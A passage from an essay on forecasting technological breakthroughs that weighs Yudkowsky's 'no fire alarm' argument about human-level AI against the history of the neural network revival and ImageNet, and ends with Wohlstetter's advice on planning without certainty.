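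Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued more broadly in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that no fire alarm would sound before human-level AI. Smoke is evidence of a fire, but people often ignore it if everyone around them stays calm. An alarm works because everyone hears it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky also pointed out that even insiders misjudge timing. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later.

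The neural network revival fits part of this argument. The results of 2011 were public and easy to ignore while colleagues kept using SVMs. But the ImageNet result then worked much like an alarm, at least in computer vision, where most contest entrants switched to neural networks within a year. Yudkowsky's examples also have a selection problem, because people retell the story of Wright's mistake but rarely mention experts who correctly predicted that something would take fifty years.

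Wohlstetter drew a more modest conclusion about Pearl Harbor, which Fischhoff quotes: "Since no magic will provide certainty, our plans must work without it". Microsoft's speech group did roughly this when it first tried deep networks on a small scale. For a company that depended on speech recognition, the experiment was worth running at a probability of 24%, and probably at 6%. The same reasoning would have justified small experiments with several methods that failed, and the cost of those experiments has to be included too.
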